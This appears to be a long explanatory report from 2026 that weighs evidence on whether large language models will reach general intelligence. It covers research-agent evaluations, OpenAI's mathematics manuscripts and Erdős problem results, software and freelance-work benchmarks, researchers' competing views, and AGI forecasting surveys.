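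The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one bug in the harness, which the researchers had to do. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

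But they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had given up on their best ideas too soon. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it had about 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

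The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use them to train better research agents. These results can't show whether AI reviewers have that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

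Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw most of the same failures. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but it did find a real dataset to test its ideas on.

Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and the research team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias probably didn't decide the outcome, since even the agents' own reviewer would have rejected the papers. A better objection is that the human authors had months and far more computing power. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6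 Astra this way.

### What the companies report about their own research

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which the agents did good work on the well-defined parts and failed at the rest.

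By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day of agent work counts the same whether it leads to a discovery or a dead end.

OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but a human intervened at least once in over half of their successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. An intervention might be a small correction or an idea that saved the project, and the published count does not distinguish between them. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. If vague tasks are more likely to have unclear outcomes, the success rates mostly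 cover well-defined tasks, which suit agents best.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Ratings that apply the same standard each month could show a real increase even if the standard is too generous, but outsiders can't tell how much judgement "leading" a piece of work required.

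Automating part of the work speeds up the whole by less than one might expect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here, f is the share of working time spent on the automated part and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If writing code takes half of researchers' time and agents make it ten times faster, research overall becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. To speed research up further, agents would have to take over reviewing and planning as well, but OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

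### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics has open-ended problems whose solutions a program can check. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that uses Lean to check answers to 68 problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026.

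Each model had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of model use and 72 hours of working time. It could run code, search an offline library of mathematics papers, and revise its proof until the checker accepted it or the budget ran out. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Epoch AI then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all its attempts, Astra solved five problems:

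| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

It solved two problems every time, but made 172 attempts at 63 others without solving any of them. Success therefore depended mostly on which problem it attempted, as METR found with GPT-5 on software tasks. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved, far more than the successful attempts alone cost.

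The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability because of the Lean requirement. An earlier OpenAI model solved a famous Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before translating it into Lean.

Progress since August has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many through a single OpenAI release. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before the test began.

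### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In that release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits them to an unreleased internal model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

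OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it reported results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems posed. These results are much more useful than earlier ones because OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model was given. When OpenAI published ten solutions in the summer, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

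About 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof. This guards against faulty reasoning, but somebody also has to confirm that the Lean statement is the problem mathematicians wanted solved. Nobody had done so when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts how a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

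The other results depend on human checking. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that few errors remain, since a company representative said that about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

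Specialists have begun to examine the most prominent claims. One manuscript concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that every non-trivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, while the manuscript makes the weaker claim that none has a real part above 11/12. In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton relays an account from October in which Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who helped develop some of the techniques used in the proof, said he believed it was correct. He and others were still reviewing it.

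It's harder to tell how much people contributed, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. A prompt might contain just the problem, or it might also suggest a method, which can be a large part of the work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that the work on the zeta function did not follow the standard procedure, and that people edited the text to make it readable.

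The originality of the results is also in dispute. Scientific American found that the main step of an earlier proof by Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine attributes such successes to great patience in combining known ideas rather than to profound insight. Mathematicians also build on published ideas, so this hardly disqualifies the work. Only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, which a patient search might find, and most of the others are general proofs. But combining existing methods is different from developing a new theory, and solving many problems can't show that a model can develop one.

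OpenAI has since made even larger claims. On 26 October it announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a part of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It published the other two but is keeping the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The proof can't count as evidence until other experts can read it.

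### Software and paid work

Agents have also completed very large software projects. In one case, they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day, to check them all. Close human review of every line was impossible, and the project must have relied heavily on automatic checks.

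A port suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do. The agents can run both and compare the results, and nobody has to decide which features users want. Even a single supervising engineer who knows the program well can contribute a lot by dividing up the work and noticing when an approach is going wrong. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so it has a commercial interest in how the port is presented.

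GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers a much wider range of jobs. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December.

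The Remote Labor Index, published a month after GDPval, gave a very different impression. Researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Each agent received the original brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on six projects, or 2.5%.

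Both results can be right. A typical GDPval task took an expert about seven hours and came with the necessary background. The freelance projects averaged about 29 hours, and many required visual skills that language models lacked. A client also needs every part of a project to be acceptable. If a project has five parts and an agent does each one acceptably half the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole project about 3% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since these first results, so the difference between the tests is now more informative than the scores.

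Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026 shows a similar decline in ordinary use, with Claude succeeding less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Users probably avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, so the decline could be steeper across all the tasks in a job. Anthropic also estimated how much of each occupation Claude could do, giving more weight to the more important tasks, and found that it could handle large parts of a few, including data entry and database design.

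### Why large projects can succeed where large puzzles fail

An agent can port half a million lines of code, although earlier models could not list 255 moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The models in the projects are newer, but they also worked under different conditions. Apple's team gave its models no tools and counted an attempt as a failure after a single illegal move. An agent that writes software can run it, read the error message and try again. Astra could keep submitting proofs to the Lean checker until one passed or its money ran out.

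Checking also keeps small errors from adding up over a long task. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps, but tests catch 99% of those mistakes and the agent fixes them, only one step in 10,000 stays wrong. Dividing the work into parts helps too, because the agent can test each part before building on it. Meyerson and colleagues used both methods to solve a million-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a small model.

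These methods depend on knowing what a correct result looks like. A compiler can identify an error on line 40, and a test can show which function gave the wrong answer. The agents in the shadow evaluations also received feedback, much of it accurate, but a comment like "the experiments are too weak" doesn't specify a better experiment. The agents needed to decide which criticism mattered most, drop days of work and start again with a different idea. The harness let them create copies of themselves with a fresh context, which could have made that new start, but they rarely used the copies this way.

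## What researchers believe, and why they disagree

Leading researchers have seen most of the evidence in the earlier sections and still disagree about whether LLMs lead to general intelligence. Their opinions are evidence, because some of them know about unpublished results and all have long experience of which methods fail. But many have money or reputation at stake, and experts have often been wrong about when advances in AI would arrive. Their reasons are more useful than the number who hold each view, especially since the skeptics disagree with each other about what LLMs lack.

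### LeCun and models of the world

LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Besides his argument about compounding errors, he believes they lack a world model. By his definition, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), a world model takes the current state of the world and an action the system is considering, and predicts the resulting state. A system with one can plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions. LeCun thinks almost none of today's agents can do this.

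His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which learns from video and other sensory data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that JEPA compresses a scene into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change, rather than predicting raw data such as pixels. In a video of a tree in the wind, it could ignore the path of each leaf. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. So far, planning with these models works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

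GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence against LeCun's view. ARC Prize reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with the mechanics written as logical rules. It used fewer moves than the human baseline, which it could hardly have done without predicting what its moves would do. An LLM can therefore build some world models, at least for games with fixed rules and exact grids.

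LeCun's claim is stronger for the physical world, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. He now emphasizes the physical world too, and argued in Seoul that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). Whether this weakness keeps an LLM from being AGI depends on how much physical work the definition of AGI includes.

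### Marcus and symbols

Marcus thinks the main gap is in handling abstract symbols. For example, the rule "to double a number, add it to itself" contains a variable, so it works even for numbers nobody has written down. He has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks do not learn such rules reliably. He recommends combining neural networks with conventional programs, an approach called neurosymbolic AI.

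Marcus now argues that the companies have quietly taken his advice. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its harness for programming. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a 3,167-line file in that code, which matches patterns with if-then rules and has 486 branch points. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) describes a November interview in which he said that every company does this but none admits it, partly because a simple story makes it easier to raise money. The article also cites a university study that classed 98.4% of Claude Code's program as infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request for an action and the program carries it out.

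The amount of code in each part does not show how much that part contributes. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, and most of that gain must have come from the models. Changing the harness then raised Astra's score to 99.9%, so Marcus is right that the surrounding software matters. But this software differs from the symbolic AI of the 1980s, whose rules contained a specialist's knowledge. As Infobae explains, a harness manages permissions, tools and memory, while the model supplies the knowledge of the subject.

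Astra makes Marcus's position harder to test. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, the user gleem quotes him as saying that the model seems to be a genuine advance and that its symbolic world models vindicate him. But if a network learned to invent those symbols in training, developers may not need to build in a separate symbolic component. Marcus could still be right that general intelligence requires symbols, but wrong that scaled-up neural networks can't learn to use them.

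In the Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander questions whether intelligence requires a clean world model. He suggests that people don't have one either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. If so, an LLM's odd mistakes show that its approximation is worse than ours, and more training might improve it.

### Sutton, Sutskever and Chollet

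Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is best known for the essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay argues that general methods that use a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. R&D World describes his recent praise for Marcus's criticism of LLMs as a reversal. But he and Marcus want opposite remedies, because Marcus would build in more structure, which the essay warns against.

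Sutton objects that LLMs imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an intelligent system needs goals and has to keep learning from experience. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards partly addresses his objection, because it trains the model on whether its own attempts succeed. But this training normally ends before the company releases the model.

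Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling". Transformer quotes his view that the field is returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". In late 2025 he said that models generalise much worse than people, and compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins, but has less general ability than a talented student who practised for 100. He later clarified that he did not expect scaling to stall, only that something important would still be missing. Rising benchmark scores therefore don't refute him, and a better reply is that companies have been doing research all along, which produced reasoning models during that period.

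François Chollet has changed his tone the most. On an earlier podcast, he called LLMs a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he guessed that a leading model would master it in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it. After Astra did so in six months, he wrote that progress had been about twice as fast as he had expected and would surprise many people. He has not, however, declared Astra to be AGI.

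### The developers' case

Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in the spring of 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years. He meant a system that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, even if it is much better at some than others. His technical reason, according to R&D World, is that better pretraining makes every later stage easier. A model that starts more capable makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas in reinforcement learning, so it learns faster.

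Brockman also said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%. That is an impression, not a measurement. Even if it is accurate, the remaining 20% could take longer than the first 80%, because models tend to master the easy tasks first.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends scaling most directly. According to Infobae, he restated in February 2026 his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training. The long rise in models' capability supports him, but it also depended on new methods such as long chains of thought. Amodei can answer that these methods worked because they gave models a new way to use more computing power.

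The developers also argue that even if LLMs don't become AGI themselves, they could find the next method if they become good enough at AI research. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve their successors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that superintelligence might be less than ten years away, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues are the best evidence against expecting this soon. Their agents handled the engineering well but gave up on their best ideas, and finding a new method would require the judgement they lacked.

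### The claim that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that current LLMs already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they compare the models with individual people, none of whom can do everything. They describe three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, and GPT-4.5 passed for human in 73% of conversations in a 2025 Turing test. The second is expert work, such as winning an olympiad gold medal or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it.

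When philosophers discussed the comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour can't be enough to prove intelligence. In principle, a huge table could store a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because an alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10^170 messages of 100 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system that fits in a data centre must exploit patterns instead of storing every case. Maudlin replied that size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good answers do not logically prove intelligence. He is right about the logic, but good answers from a system of realistic size could still be strong evidence of intelligence.

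Daniel Story found a more damaging problem in the comment's definition of general intelligence. It defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but the comment later dismisses the demand for physical abilities as bias in favour of humans. If humans set the standard, some physical abilities may be part of general intelligence.

Marcus co-wrote a reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that a system can match people's answers by a different process and then fail where people would not. In one experiment, LLMs often gave the same verdicts as people on the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement while the models stayed confident. This difference matters in practice, but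 some of their other evidence is old, including job-automation studies from 2023.

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that Chen's group weakened the original idea. Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Marcus made his definition stricter. Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, but later turned to ten requirements from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence.

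### Learning after deployment

Companies normally freeze an LLM's parameters when they release it. An accounts clerk in a new job might learn that one supplier sends every invoice twice, and over several months she would also get better at spotting invoices that look wrong. A model in the same job would still have the same parameters a year later.

Memory tools can replace part of this learning. The harness can save a note about the supplier and add it to the prompt whenever an invoice from that supplier arrives. Notes work less well for the clerk's ability to spot suspicious invoices, because she can't fully explain what she looks for. Expert systems had the same limitation. Transformer recounts how researchers in the 1970s turned doctors' rules for diagnosing infections into a program, but had to leave out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words.

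A long context can supply some of what notes leave out. If the prompt contains 500 old invoices and shows which ones were fraudulent, the model may pick up a pattern that nobody has described. But long tasks can exceed even a large context. A run of Vending-Bench lasts more than 20 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context 20 times, so the harness has to drop or summarise old material and may lose a detail that seemed unimportant at the time.

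Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its reasoning. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 that a model with frozen parameters can learn how a new game works. But each game started afresh, so the result can't show whether playing 54 games would make Astra better at the 55th.

The more direct solution is to keep changing the parameters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 study from MIT, a model wrote its own study material about a passage and trained on it. It then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. As it studied more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters store many things, so a change that teaches one fact can damage another. A company would also have to store a separate version of the network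 for each customer and check that the changes had not made it unsafe.

Developers can instead collect experience centrally and train a new version for everyone. Google's Flash models 3.6 and 3.8 came out six weeks apart, and the later one was much better at long searches. But a general update is unlikely to teach the model how a particular office works.

Chen and colleagues answer a related complaint, that LLMs need far more examples than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. This is a fair answer about the speed of learning, but it does not address the trouble LLMs have continuing to learn after training. That limitation is real, though it is an overstatement to say that LLMs can't learn anything after training. External memory may be enough for jobs that last hours or days, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a job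 that takes a person months to master.

### How soon a new method might come

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that AGI isn't necessarily far away if it requires a new method, though many skeptics conclude that it must be. He asks how often advances of the necessary size have occurred, and dates modern deep learning to 16 years ago and the transformer to nine. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

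In a common form of the rule, if t years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within the next x years is x/(t + x). This reproduces his estimates of a 25% chance within about three years for an advance as large as the transformer, and within about five for one as large as deep learning:

| Years from now | As large as the transformer (t = 9) | As large as deep learning (t = 16) |
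|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 20 | 69% | 56% |

The formula uses no information about AI except a date, so the result depends on which advances count as equally large. If the reasoning models of 2024 count, t is only two years and the chance reaches 25% in eight months. The estimate is also for the invention of a method, not the arrival of AGI. Nine years after the transformer, most researchers do not think AGI has arrived, and it might need more than one further advance.

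Alexander replies that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies already have the computers to test a new method at full size. He also expects them to try existing proposals quickly if LLMs stop improving. His argument shows that being confident that LLMs will fall short is not enough reason to be confident that AGI is decades away, though it does not show that AGI is near.

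### What the surveys asked

Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) calls LeCun's doubts about scaling "more or less consensus". The best support for this is a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

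The question did not cover when AGI might arrive, so a respondent who expected it in 2028 after one more invention would give the same answer as one who expected it never to arrive. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the report came out, so some respondents may have been thinking only of larger pretraining runs.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The experts' forecasts therefore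 imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), although combining two medians in this way is only approximate.

In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, published a median date of 2042. The respondents answered in December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so the results reflect opinion at an earlier stage of the technology.

In an earlier AI Impacts survey, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023, the group asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Forecasts that shift this much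 with the wording or within a year are poor evidence about dates, though they show few researchers think the question is settled.

### Past forecasts and present interests

Skeptics have often underestimated what training could achieve. In January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could say what happens to the object. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released, Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. He later predicted correctly that GPT-5 would disappoint people. But it was still a large advance over GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and it disappointed people partly because many had expected AGI.

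Optimists have more often been wrong about timing. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote just over 80% of the company's code in May 2026, and most companies use AI much less. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train them. OpenAI did announce its research intern in September 2026, as promised, but the company set the goal and measured the result itself.

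People remember spectacular mistakes better than dull successes, so these well-known cases can't show which side is more accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared its panel's predictions with later results, and thinks recent benchmark scores suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Both sides also have interests to protect. Brockman, Amodei and Pachocki help to run companies that depend on investors' confidence in LLMs. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, declared on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion for his alternative, and he has warned that the leading AI companies are a bubble (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Marcus's reputation rests on LLMs falling short,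 and he describes the design of Claude Code as a "massive vindication for me personally".

Statements against the speaker's interest or earlier opinion therefore deserve extra weight. One example is Chollet's admission that progress was faster than he had expected. Willison (2026) quotes another from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had been skeptical of generative AI. In early 2026, Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6, released about three weeks earlier, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions "one of these days".
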